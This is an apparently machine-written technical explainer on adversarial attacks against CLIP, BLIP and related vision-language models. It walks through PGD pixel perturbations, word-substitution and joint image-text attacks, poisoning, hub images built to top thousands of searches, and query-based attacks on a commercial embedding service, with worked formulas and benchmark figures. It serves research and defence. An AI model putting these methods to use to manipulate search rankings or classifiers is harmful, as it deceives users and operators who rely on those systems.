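# Adversarial attacks on CLIP, BLIP and similar image-text models, and why defences lag behind those for image classifiers

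## How do CLIP and BLIP work, and where can an attacker interfere?

Vision-language models are neural networks that learn from images paired with text, mostly pictures and captions collected from the web. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best known. ALBEF (2021) and BLIP (2022), both from Salesforce Research, are trained in a similar way, with additional tasks. People use such models to sort images into categories, search picture collections by typing a sentence, write captions, and let language models take in images. Most of these uses depend on a score for how well a text fits an image. Researchers call the matching of images with text "alignment", which is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values.

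Attackers can corrupt that score by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice, writing a misleading word on an object before photographing it, or planting false captions in a model's training data. Image classifiers, which are unimodal (they take only one kind of input), share some of these weaknesses, and researchers have worked on defending them for more than a decade. Defences for vision-language models came later and cover less. In *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships*, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) observed that existing defences dealt mainly with altered images in classification and neglected attacks that also alter the text.

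### Two encoders and a cosine

CLIP contains two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a vector. One takes an image and the other a text, and both produce vectors of the same length, which researchers call embeddings. A picture of a dog and the sentence "a photo of a dog" should end up with embeddings that point in similar directions. CLIP measures this with the cosine of the angle between them:

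$$s(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert\,\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

Here f is the image encoder and g is the text encoder. Dividing by the two vectors' lengths leaves only their directions, so the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Even good matches usually score far below 1 in CLIP, and a text's score matters only in comparison with the scores of the other candidate texts.

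Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes all N × N cosines between the images and the texts. N of these belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatched ones. Contrastive training raises the cosines of the true pairs and lowers the others, by minimising this loss:

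$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(I_i,T_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(I_i,T_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts scores into positive shares that add up to 1. For image i, it gives the share assigned to the image's own caption among all N captions in the batch. The loss approaches zero as that share approaches 1. A corresponding term, L_text, compares each caption with all N images, and the full loss is the average of the two terms.

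A conventional classifier learns a fixed set of categories, whereas CLIP's loss treats the other captions in an image's batch as the wrong answers. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Align before Fuse*, which introduced ALBEF, that a supposedly mismatched web caption may describe an image well, while the image's own caption may mention things the picture does not show. Right and wrong answers are therefore less clearly separated than in a labelled dataset of dogs and cats, and a defender who wants CLIP to keep giving the right answer under attack faces the same ambiguity.

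The temperature τ is a positive number that sets how sharply the softmax separates nearby cosines. Cosines span a narrow range, and dividing them by a small τ stretches the differences. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. OpenAI's released CLIP software returns cosines multiplied by 100.

### Classification and search with the same score

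Zero-shot classification requires no training on the categories in question. The user writes one sentence per category, often from a template such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The model picks the category whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

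Suppose that a photograph has a cosine of 0.27 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 with "a photo of a cat". Multiplication by 100 turns these into 27 and 24, and the softmax gives

$$p(\text{dog})=\frac{e^{27}}{e^{27}+e^{24}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}\approx 0.95,$$

which leaves about 5% for the cat. Without the multiplier, the same two cosines would give 51% and 49%. At the starting temperature of 0.07 they would give 61% and 39%. The 95% thus reflects a gap of 0.03 in cosine and a particular temperature, and it would be a mistake to read it as the degree to which the photograph resembles a dog. It also depends on the list of candidates, since the softmax divides 100% among whatever sentences the user supplied, even if none of them fits.

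OpenAI's examples show similarly narrow leads. One image, compared with "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat", yields 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. These softmax probabilities imply that "a diagram" led "a dog" by a cosine difference of only about 0.055. In another example, which uses the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset, "snake" wins with 65% against 12% for "turtle", a lead of less than 0.02. To get the dog photograph classified as a cat, an attacker has to shift the difference between the two cosines by a little more than 0.03. How hard this is also depends on how far a permitted change to the pixels can move the image's embedding.

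Image-text retrieval uses the same cosines to rank a longer list. Given an image, the system ranks every caption in a collection, and given a caption, it ranks every image. Temperature doesn't affect the ranking, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. The usual measure is R@1, the share of queries whose top result is correct. R@5 and R@10 count a query as a success if a correct item appears in the top five or ten. *BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports CLIP's results on the 1,000-image test set of Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with several captions each. Without any training on that collection, CLIP put a correct caption first for 88.0% of the images and the correct image first for 68.7% of the captions. Finding the image is harder, partly because each caption has only one correct image, while each image has several correct captions.

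### What ALBEF and BLIP add

CLIP encodes images and text separately and compares them only at the end, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This makes search fast, since a system can compute the embeddings of a whole collection once and store them. It also means that everything relevant about an image has to fit into one vector before the model compares it with the text, and Li, Selvaraju and colleagues argued that models of this design cannot capture more complex interactions between image and text. ALBEF and BLIP keep the separate encoders but add a component that processes both inputs together through cross-attention, in which the representation of each word draws on those of individual image patches. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, call ALBEF a "fused" model and CLIP an "aligned" one. BLIP is also a fused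 model in this sense.

BLIP learns from three objectives at once. The contrastive objective trains the separate encoders much as in CLIP, but a slowly updated copy of the model supplies softer targets, so that training does not fully penalise a "wrong" caption that happens to fit. For the matching objective, the fusing component receives an image and a text, and a final layer estimates whether they belong together. Random mismatches would make this too easy, so training favours mismatched pairs with high contrastive similarity scores, which the model can only tell apart by learning finer details. The captioning objective trains BLIP to produce the caption one word at a time from the image and the words so far. ALBEF also uses the contrastive and matching objectives, but it learns to fill in hidden words instead of generating captions.

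BLIP and ALBEF both search in two steps. BLIP first uses cosine similarity to shortlist candidates, 256 on the COCO dataset and 128 on Flickr30K, and then re-ranks them by the slower matching score. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues found that re-ranking 128 candidates on Flickr30K raised ALBEF's average recall (the mean of R@1, R@5 and R@10) from 97.3% to 98.6% for finding captions and from 91.0% to 94.0% for finding images. An attacker can therefore target either score, by pushing the correct caption off the shortlist so that it never reaches the matching step, or by making it rank lower in the re-ranking.

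ALBEF and BLIP use a contrastive objective like CLIP's, but neither model starts from CLIP's weights. Waseda and colleagues describe both as fundamentally built on CLIP, which is true of the objective but not the weights. Each model's image encoder began as a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on ImageNet. Whether an image that deceives CLIP also deceives BLIP can only be determined by experiment.

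### How researchers define and measure an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced early ones for image classifiers by searching for a barely perceptible change that maximised the network's prediction error. They also found that the same change could mislead a different network trained on a different part of the dataset.

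Claiming that a model is robust means little without specifying which attacks it resists. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack tries to cause any error, while a targeted attack tries to cause a specific one. Against CLIP, an untargeted attack lowers the cosine similarity between an image and its correct text, and a targeted attack raises the similarity between the image and a text the attacker chooses.

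Researchers usually define an attacker's capabilities by a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε for some measure of distance D. For images, D is most often the largest change to any single colour value. Ordinary image files store these values on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to two steps. Each change is small, but the attacker can coordinate changes to all 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours.

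Attack budgets are based on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct answer the same. This assumption is safe for pixels but less safe for text, because replacing a single word can make a true caption false. Zhang and colleagues allowed a change of 2/255 to the image and one token (a word or a piece of one) in the text, and chose a text attack that looks for substitutes close in meaning. Carlini and colleagues call the pixel-budget threat model "highly limited", since real attackers need not respect it, but they defend it, arguing that a model that fails within such a narrow limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats.

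*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the system fully, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between. White-box access to CLIP is a realistic assumption because anyone can download the weights. An attacker without access to the target can still compute an adversarial example on another model and hope that it also works on the target. This is called transfer, and its success tends to determine whether a laboratory attack matters to a closed commercial system.

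Knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested, and consider tests with unmodified standard attacks to be of very limited use. They reason that existing attacks were tuned against existing defences. A new defence may merely disrupt the gradients (the directions in which the error grows fastest) that an attack relies on, while all the harmful inputs remain and an attacker can find them by another method.

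Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on inputs altered by a specific attack within a specific budget. Finding the worst permitted change exactly is usually infeasible, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a stronger attack may lower. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which depends on whether images the model already got wrong are counted. If a model classifies 60 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 15 after it, the attack has overturned 45 of 60 correct answers, a success rate of 75%. A paper that counts all 85 wrong answers, including the 40 that were wrong before the attack, could report 85%.

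### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, that is, training on adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

L is the model's loss on an input x with correct label y, θ is the model's weights, and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ in S that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which finds the weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as small as possible. In practice, the program attacks the current model on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked images. The attack is usually projected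 gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps while keeping the total change within S. An attack of ten steps adds ten passes through the network to every update.

If the true inner maximum of the loss were close to zero for every input, no permitted change could mislead the model. PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They tested only image classifiers on two small datasets, and they did not rule out isolated inputs with higher loss that gradient steps miss.

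Every symbol in the formula has an obvious meaning for an image classifier, but several are less clear for CLIP. A text replaces the label y, and the attacker may alter that text as well as the image. The defender has to decide whether θ covers the image encoder, the text encoder or both. The loss depends on which other texts serve as wrong answers. Waseda and colleagues write the joint version with an inner maximum over image and text changes together. The text changes are discrete choices between words, so PGD's small steps do not apply to them directly. Few groups can afford to repeat training on 400 million pairs with an attack inside every step, so most defenders start with the finished model and train it further on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial fine-tuning.

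### Points of entry

An attacker can interfere most directly by changing the image's pixels, which only requires control of the image file when the model receives it. PGD is the usual method, while AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, tests defences more strictly.

An attacker can change the text input wherever outsiders write the captions or queries. BERT-Attack replaces important words with plausible substitutes. Co-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, and the later SGA change the image and text together. Waseda and colleagues give a commercial motive, since manipulating pictures or descriptions could push an item up or down a recommendation system's rankings.

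A typographic attack places visible text in the picture and requires no computation. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP learns to read text in images as a by-product of its training, so a handwritten label on an object can draw its prediction away from the object itself. Perturbation budgets do not describe this attack, because the text is in plain sight and the attacker relies on people ignoring it.

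Attackers can tamper with training data because much of it comes from the open web. Poisoning means planting harmful examples there before training starts. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that ties a chosen trigger, such as a small patch, to a chosen error. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacker must control both some of the training data and the input that later carries the trigger. Li and colleagues, who developed BLIP, added a filter that discards web captions that do not match their images, but they built it to remove accidental noise and did not test it against deliberately planted pairs.

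The image encoder can be a shared weak point because training one from scratch is expensive, so developers often build on an existing one. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes how BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, connects a ready-made image encoder to a language model without changing the weights of either. Large vision-language models such as LLaVA, which feed images to a language model through an encoder, often use CLIP's. An attacker can download CLIP's encoder, use it to compute an altered image, and try that image on every product that contains the same encoder, without knowing anything about the product's language model.

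## How does a small change to an image mislead CLIP?

An attacker who has CLIP's weights can compute, for every colour value in an image, whether raising or lowering it would favour a wrong answer. Changing every value by a step or two of brightness in its harmful direction can shift the image's embedding enough that a different text matches it better.

### PGD on the photograph of a dog

To attack zero-shot classification, the attacker first encodes the candidate sentences. Their embeddings stay fixed from then on, so the attack only has to run the image encoder. It then needs a loss that grows as CLIP becomes less sure of the right answer, and the usual choice is L(x) = −log p(dog). With two candidates, the gradient of this loss with respect to the image x is

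$$\nabla_x L=\frac{p(\text{cat})}{\tau}\,\nabla_x\big[s(x,\text{cat})-s(x,\text{dog})\big]$$

Raising the loss therefore means raising the cat sentence's cosine relative to the dog sentence's. With more candidates, the attack lowers the correct cosine and raises the wrong ones, with most weight on those that CLIP already finds likely. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes gradients for the weights during training, yields a slope for each of the 150,528 colour values. PGD then repeats one update:

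$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k))\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, α is the step size, and Π (the projection) moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. If α is one brightness level and the budget is two, a colour value of 120 can end anywhere from 118 to 122. If its slope is positive in the first three rounds, the value rises to 121, then to 122, and the projection keeps it at 122 in the third round. If the slope turns negative in the fourth round, the value returns to 121. The attacker recomputes the gradient each round because the slopes are only reliable close to the current image.

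The dog photograph started with cosines of 0.27 for the dog sentence and 0.24 for the cat sentence, which gave the dog 95%. Suppose that PGD lowers the first by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02. The cosines are now 0.25 and 0.26, and

$$p(\text{dog})=\frac{e^{25}}{e^{25}+e^{26}}=\frac{1}{1+e}\approx 0.27,$$

which leaves 73% for the cat. The difference between the cosines has moved by 0.04. If the effects of the colour values simply added up, and each value moved by two steps, each would have to contribute only a little over one ten-millionth per step.

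The embedding doesn't have to move far either. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, write the change in the lead of one text over another as a product of two vectors. In the example,

$$\Delta\big(s_{\text{cat}}-s_{\text{dog}}\big)=(t_{\text{cat}}-t_{\text{dog}})\cdot\Delta r,$$

where the t's are the text embeddings and Δr is the movement of the image embedding, all scaled to length 1 before the subtraction. Suppose the two sentences have a cosine of 0.9 with each other. Their difference then has a length of about 0.45, and a movement of 0.09 along it is enough to change the lead by 0.04. That is a rotation of about five degrees. Movement at right angles to the difference leaves the lead unchanged, however large it is.

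### Attacks that need no class list

The attack above requires the correct label and the full list of candidates. A search system has no such list, and an attacker may not know which sentences a classifier will use. Zhang and colleagues, who devised Co-Attack, therefore attacked the embedding itself in their image-only tests. They looked for the permitted image whose embedding differs most from the original's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the original image, so the slope there is also zero and the search has to start from a slightly randomised copy.

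This attack uses no text, so the altered image may disrupt CLIP's comparisons with whatever texts it is later given. But the attacker does not control where the embedding ends up, and may use up the allowed perturbation on directions that hardly affect the ranking. An attacker who knows the image's true captions can do better by directly lowering the image's cosine similarity with them.

Results on Flickr30K fit this reasoning. Zhang and colleagues ran ten PGD steps at 2/255 against the embedding of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder (a mid-sized vision transformer). They reported an attack success rate of 56.2% on caption retrieval. Cui and colleagues used the same kind of encoder and the same budget, but ran 20 steps and minimised the cosine similarity with the true captions. The share of images for which a correct caption ranked first (R@1) fell from 82.6% to 0.3%, and a correct caption appeared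 in the top ten for 1.4% of images. The extra steps probably account for part of the difference, and the two groups reported different measures.

Two later image-text models did little better in the same test. SigLIP, which uses a different contrastive loss, fell from 88.3% to 1.0%. CoCa, which also learns to write captions, fell from 89.1% to 6.9%. CoCa also had a larger image encoder, so the test can't show whether captioning helped.

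### How far undefended CLIP falls

Cui and colleagues report the broadest figures for classification. They tested CLIP with the smaller ViT-B/32 encoder on 16 datasets, and its average accuracy fell from 65.60% on unaltered images to 0.35% on images attacked at 2/255. They used two white-box attacks from AutoAttack, with 20 iterations each. Both are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE raises the loss L described above. Targeted APGD-DLR pushes the image towards particular wrong classes, and its loss depends on ratios of score differences, so it doesn't change when CLIP multiplies all cosines by 100. An image counted as robust only if CLIP classified it correctly before the attacks and after each one.

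This test used only part of the AutoAttack suite, but a stronger test could hardly change the conclusion, because it could only lower accuracies that are already close to zero. CLIP's accuracy under attack was at most 0.63% on each of the 16 datasets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it was 0.11%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Half that budget is nearly as damaging. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that ten-step PGD at 1/255 lowers the same encoder's average accuracy across nine datasets from 59.6% to 2.4%. The table lists some of these results alongside those of Cui and colleagues at 2/255.

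| Dataset | Unaltered, first test | Attacked at 1/255 | Unaltered, second test | Attacked at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.7% | 14.7% | 88.7% | 0.6% |
| Oxford Pets | 87.4% | 1.0% | 87.3% | 0.1% |
| Food101 | 83.9% | 0.7% | 83.5% | 0.1% |
| DTD (textures) | 40.6% | 3.0% | 41.4% | 0.4% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 58.5% | 1.1% | 60.1% | 0.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 52.0% | 0.0% | 58.6% | 0.5% |

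Caltech101 is the only one of the nine datasets on which CLIP keeps a noticeable share of its accuracy at 1/255. High accuracy on unaltered images doesn't explain this, since CLIP does about as well on pets and food but loses nearly all its accuracy there. The result for cars looks odd because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so it cannot make a model more robust. But the two tests differ in their attacks and in their accuracy on unaltered images, so gaps of half a percentage point between them mean little.

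### Making an image match a chosen text

An attacker can also decide what the image should match. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, took 100 ImageNet pictures, assigned each a random wrong label, and used PGD to minimise

$$1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(T_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The main target was ImageBind, a model that places images, text, sound and other inputs in one embedding space and whose image encoder started from CLIP's. Before the attack, the pictures had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 with the attacker's labels, while correctly matched pairs averaged 0.29. After an attack at 1/255, the average similarity with the attacker's labels was 0.57. ImageBind then chose the attacker's label for 93% of the pictures, although it had correctly recognised only 67% of the unaltered ones. At 4/255 and above, the attack succeeded every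 time.

The attack moved the cosine by 0.48, compared with the dog photograph's lead of 0.03 over the cat. It ran for 7,500 iterations, far more than most tests use, so the result shows what an attacker can achieve with enough computation, even within the smallest common perturbation budget. In CLIP-like models, a true caption rarely scores much above 0.3 with an unaltered image, but an altered image can score almost twice that with a false caption.

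An attacker does not need access to the model's weights. Zhang, Jha and colleagues also attacked Amazon's Titan, a commercial embedding service whose internals are secret. They submitted trial images and kept the random changes that brought the returned embedding closer to the target, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 and using up to 100,000 queries per image. When they started from images already altered to deceive public models, Titan assigned the wrong label in 42% of cases, at a cost of about $108 per 100 images. The success rate was 30% when they started from unaltered images.

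### Inflating a score and topping many searches

Developers of image generators often use CLIPScore, a measure based on CLIP's cosine, to check whether a picture fits its prompt. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) optimised one picture to score highly on ten prompts at once, which gave the titles and painters of famous artworks. Their loss has three parts: the negative average cosine with the prompts, a penalty on the variance between the ten cosines, so that no prompt dominates, and a penalty on pixel values outside a valid range. Starting from an image of sunflowers, they reached an average near 0.66, whereas well-matched pairs score about 0.3.

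FoCLIP sets no limit on how far the picture may depart from the original, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of small changes. The result still matters to anyone who treats a high CLIPScore as proof that a picture matches its text. Chen and colleagues found that converting FoCLIP pictures to greyscale cut their scores by 63% on average, compared with 8.5% for ordinary pictures. The detector they built on this difference was 91% accurate, but they tuned its thresholds on the same images they used to test it. They also argued that evading the detector would be difficult, but did not try an attack designed to do so.

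Optimising for many texts is easier than it sounds, because the average of the cosines reduces to a single product:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos\big(f(x),g(T_j)\big)=\frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}\cdot c,\qquad c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{g(T_j)}{\lVert g(T_j)\rVert}$$

The attacker computes the centre of the text embeddings once, then alters the image so that its embedding moves towards that centre. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) used this method to make one image appear at the top of thousands of unrelated searches. Information-retrieval researchers call an item that happens to lie close to many queries a "hub", and this attack creates hubs deliberately.

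They computed c from 100 captions in the COCO dataset, altered one image with PGD at 16/255, and added it to a collection of 5,000 images. They then searched the collection with 25,000 captions using OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, the altered image came first for 84.4% of the captions, and the share for which the correct image came first fell from 48.5% to 11.3%. With a ResNet-50, the altered image came first for 97.6%, and the correct image's share fell from 28.3% to 1.4%. Against ImageBind, an altered image came first for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most prominent accidental hub. The limit on the change was eight times the 2/255 used in the classification tests, so these figures do not show that a barely visible change would achieve the same.

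The attack exploits the fact that models with two encoders place images and texts in separate regions of the embedding space. In ImageBind, a random text has an average cosine similarity of 0.219 with other texts, but a random image averages only 0.014 with texts. Even an image and its true caption average 0.311. The centre of the captions averages 0.454 with the individual captions. An image altered to approach this centre reached an average of 0.392, so it was closer to a typical caption than that caption's own image was.

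The attack was less effective when the query was an image rather than text. Among 200 bird photographs, the altered image ranked first for only 4.1% of queries in OpenCLIP with a vision transformer, although it was in the top ten for 90.7%. Zhang, Suya and colleagues attribute the difference to the model placing images and texts in separate regions of its embedding space, so that a cosine similarity of 0.39 is unusually high between an image and a text but not between two images.

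A seller who wants to advertise to people searching for one kind of product can compute c from those searches alone. Against ImageBind, images aimed at a cluster of related captions ranked first for every caption in the cluster and for 8.6% of the others. The operator of a search system can lower the scores of items that lie close to a large bank of typical queries. With this defence, the all-purpose hubs never ranked first, but hubs aimed at a cluster still ranked first for 95.3% of its captions, because the bank contained few queries like those captions.

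### Does contrastive training make CLIP unusually fragile?

Undefended image classifiers also lose nearly all their accuracy under attack, as Mądry and colleagues found in 2017 using PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. That budget is four times the 2/255 that reduced CLIP's accuracy to 0.35%, so the two results do not show which kind of model is weaker. A fair comparison would use the same encoder, images and attack for both. It would also need budgets well below 2/255, because two models cannot be ranked if both have zero accuracy.

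*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) comes closest to a direct comparison, and found zero-shot CLIP more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 than standard image models. However, the standard models had a final layer trained on the dataset's labels, while CLIP classified images by matching them to sentences. CLIP's greater vulnerability may therefore be due as much to its lack of training on the task as to its contrastive loss.

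In contrast, *Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) found in a quick test that unmodified CLIP withstood attack better than XCiT-L12, an adversarially trained classifier. The test used FGSM, an attack that takes only a single step along the gradient. CLIP fails completely against attacks that take ten or twenty steps, so the result probably reflects FGSM's weakness more than CLIP's robustness.

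Research on models trained only on images suggests a possible reason for this fragility. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) compared models trained with and without labels on small images. Self-supervised contrastive training uses no labels and treats every other image as a wrong match, even one showing the same kind of object. This spreads the embeddings evenly and leaves less space between classes. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was 1.19 for the self-supervised model and 1.98 for a model trained with labels and a contrastive loss. The models trained with labels also lost less accuracy under attack. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from pushing apart images that belong together, not from the contrastive loss itself. CLIP's training does something similar when it treats a fitting caption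 from another pair as wrong, but the study did not test CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues compared two image-text models, ALBEF and CLIP, both with ViT-B/16 image encoders. At 2/255 on Flickr30K, the image attack succeeded less often against ALBEF than against CLIP when the models retrieved captions (48.7% against 56.2%), but more often when they retrieved images (48.9% against 43.7%). On COCO, it succeeded more often against ALBEF on both tasks. They concluded that the two models' training objectives made no significant difference to robustness. Since ALBEF also trains with a contrastive loss, the comparison tests only the objectives that ALBEF adds and cannot rule out contrastive training as a cause of vulnerability. The attack was also fairly weak, as the later results on Flickr30K show.

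The type of image encoder made a more consistent difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced CLIP's vision transformer with a ResNet-101, the image attack succeeded more often on both datasets and in both directions of search. In searches for Flickr30K captions, its success rate rose from 56.2% to 63.3%.

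## What does an attacker gain by changing image and text together?

The attacks described so far change only the image. An attacker who can also reword the caption has a second way to lower its match with the image, and reworded captions transfer between models far better than altered pixels do. Changing both therefore helps most when the attacker cannot see the target model's weights. But some of this gain is doubtful, because a caption with one word replaced may no longer describe the image.

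### Replacing a word

PGD works on images because changing a colour value by one step still produces an image. For text, CLIP first turns each token into a vector. An attacker can compute a gradient for that vector, but a small move along the gradient usually ends at a point that matches no word. The nearest real word may be so far away that the gradient is little help in predicting its effect. Text attacks therefore try actual words and keep the most damaging one.

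BERT-Attack finds those words with BERT, a language model that learned to fill in hidden words. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, designed it for text classifiers. It hides each word of a sentence in turn and measures how much the classifier's score for the correct label falls:

$$I(w_i)=o_y(S)-o_y(S_{\setminus w_i})$$

Here S is the sentence, o_y is the score for the correct label y, and the last term is that score when word i is hidden. The attack starts with the word that lowers the score most when hidden, and takes BERT's most likely words for that position as candidates. The original word stays in BERT's input, because if it were hidden, "dog" would fit "I like the cat" as well as "cat" does. The attack tries each candidate, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and moves on to the next word until the label changes.

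Captions have no label, so when Zhang and colleagues used BERT-Attack on vision-language models, they changed its goal to finding the word replacement that moves the text's embedding furthest from the original.

A replacement word that fits its context may still change the meaning. Li, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that BERT sometimes produces antonyms or unrelated words. They also asked people to label examples from MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. People agreed with the official label for 90% of the original examples and 70% of the altered ones. For film reviews, the figures were 91% and 85%. Captions are especially exposed. If an attack changes "a man in a red coat" to "a man in a blue coat", the caption is still fluent but no longer fits the picture, so a lower matching score is correct.

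### Why two attacks can cancel out

If an attacker runs an image attack and a text attack separately, each moves its own embedding away from the original without accounting for where the other embedding is going. The dog photograph and its sentence had a cosine of 0.27, or an angle of about 74 degrees. If each attack rotates its embedding by ten degrees in the same plane, the result depends only on the directions. Rotating them apart gives 94 degrees and a cosine of −0.08. Rotating both the same way leaves the cosine at 0.27, although both embeddings have moved away from their originals. Rotating them towards each other raises the cosine to 0.58.

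Such exact cancellation is unlikely in real embeddings because they have hundreds of dimensions, but Zhang and colleagues found partial conflict between image and text changes. In their tests of visual entailment, where a model decides whether a sentence follows from a picture, altering only the image changed ALBEF's verdict in 77.3% of cases, while altering image and text independently changed it in 70.6%. TCL, a fused model with ALBEF's architecture but different training objectives, showed the same pattern, with 72.5% for the image alone and 66.5% for both.

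Co-Attack avoids the conflict by working in sequence. It replaces the word first, because the choice of words is limited and allows no fine adjustment. It then holds the altered text fixed and uses PGD to find an image change that suits it. For a model with separate encoders, such as CLIP, the image step solves

$$\max_{I'}\;D\big(f(I'),f(I)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f(I'),g(T')\big)$$

within the perturbation budget. I is the original image, I′ is the altered image, T′ is the altered text, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term pushes the image's embedding away from its original position, as in the image-only attack. The second pushes it away from the altered text. Zhang and colleagues set the weight α to 3 and found that values from 1 to 5 gave similar results. For a fused model, they apply the same idea to the single embedding that represents image and text together. In visual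 entailment, this raised the success rate to 79.3% for ALBEF and 76.4% for TCL, a little above the image-only attack.

The gain was larger for CLIP. Zhang and colleagues tested a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder on Flickr30K, using an image budget of 2/255 and replacing one word. For caption retrieval at R@1, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time when they changed only the text, 56.2% when they changed only the image, 64.0% when they changed both independently and 73.8% with Co-Attack. Coordination made a bigger difference at R@10, where an attack succeeds only if it pushes every correct caption out of the top ten. There the success rate rose from 52.9% for independent attacks to 74.9% for Co-Attack.

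Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the R@1 test in *Set-level Guidance Attack* and obtained 79.8% for independent attacks and 93.3% for Co-Attack. These figures probably measure something different from those of Zhang and colleagues. If Zhang and colleagues counted percentage points of recall lost, and CLIP initially answered about 80% of the queries correctly, the two sets of results agree closely. The later figures also show that independent attacks gain little from each other. Alone, the image attack succeeded on 70.9% of queries and the text attack on 28.3%. If these successes were unrelated, at least one attack would succeed on about 79% of queries, very close to the 79.8% obtained with the independent pair.

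Results for ALBEF were less clear. On Flickr30K, the success rates were 7.7% for attacking the text alone, 60.0% for the image alone, 65.7% for both independently and 70.6% for Co-Attack. But Zhang and colleagues also tried an image-only attack with a better search method, which uses gradients from several scaled copies of the image, and it reached 70.2%. On COCO, Co-Attack did slightly worse than independent attacks, with 58.8% against 60.5%.

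An attacker who has the model's weights hardly needs to change the text, since the 20-step image attack by Cui and colleagues left almost no correct captions ranked first. Co-Attack's main advantage over ten-step image attacks is efficiency.

### Attacking a model whose weights are secret

Lu and colleagues also tested how well these attacks transfer. They attacked ALBEF with the usual limits of 2/255 and one word, then gave the altered Flickr30K pairs to TCL and CLIP. The table shows success rates for caption retrieval at R@1.

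| Attack computed on ALBEF | On ALBEF itself | On TCL | On CLIP (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (PGD) | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% |
| Text only (BERT-Attack) | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% |
| Both, independently | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% |
| Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% |
| SGA | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% |

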